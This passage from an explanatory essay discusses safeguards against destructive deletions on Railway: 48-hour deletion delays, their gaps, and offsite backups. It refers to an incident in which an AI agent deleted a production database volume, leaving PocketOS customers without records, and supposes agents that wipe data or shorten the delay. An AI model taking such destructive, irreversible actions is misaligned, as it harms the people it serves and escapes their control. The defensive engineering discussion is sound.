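Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the dashboard's delay. Railway schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. It restores the volume if someone cancels, and otherwise destroys the data when the time runs out. The code in the post delayed a deletion only if the request asked for a delay and identified both the user and the change. If any of these was missing, the code deleted the volume immediately and irreversibly.

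Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for API deletions a week after the incident. The service doesn't have to distinguish mistaken deletions from deliberate ones, because it delays both. The customer tells them apart afterwards, when the effects are visible.

Delaying deletions can take much less human effort than confirming them. Suppose a company's scripts delete 10,000 volumes a year and 10 of those deletions are mistakes. With confirmation, people have to approve or reject all 10,000 deletions, which could lead to the careless approvals that Willison warned about. With a delay, they only have to notice and reverse the 10 mistakes.

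The 48-hour delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. Crane found out almost immediately because his customers depended on the database. If the agent had deleted a rarely used archive that Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday, before anyone returned to work. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. Railway's published code accepts a signal that ends the wait early, so the protection depends on who can send it.

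Delaying one operation doesn't protect data from others with the same effect. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a production volume, and was told that Railway could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours, but not a wiped one. An agent with direct access to the database could also erase every record without deleting the volume.

The delay can also confuse people and programs that mean to delete something. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting an unused volume after the change, seeing it still listed, and repeating the deletion several times in different ways. Railway reported success each time without mentioning the 48-hour delay. That volume cost about two cents a month, but a test system that creates and deletes fifty 10-gigabyte volumes a day would always have about 1,000 gigabytes awaiting deletion.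 Customers who need to erase personal data immediately can't, because the data remains for two more days.

### Backups beyond the same request

Separate backups protect against wiped volumes and erased records as well as deletions, as long as the request that destroys the original can't reach the copy. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups independently of the volume, so customers can still use them after deleting it. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from after the incident, still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and says only offsite copies survive the deletion of a volume or project.

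The guide recommends automatic daily copies and gives a storage price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, so keeping 14 daily copies of 100 gigabytes each would cost about $21 a month. With daily copies, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of facing a three-month gap. Storing the copies with another provider is safer, because an account-wide token might also be able to delete copies in the same Railway account. The guide also advises customers to practise restoring their copies, since a backup is unverified until someone has restored it.

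Recovery doesn't undo the harm done in the meantime. PocketOS got its data back, but its customers had already spent a Saturday without their records. Some actions can't be reversed at all once they take effect, such as emailing a private document to a stranger. Other actions can be delayed to leave time to catch mistakes. A payment company could hold each refund for 48 hours before sending the money, but every customer would have to wait.
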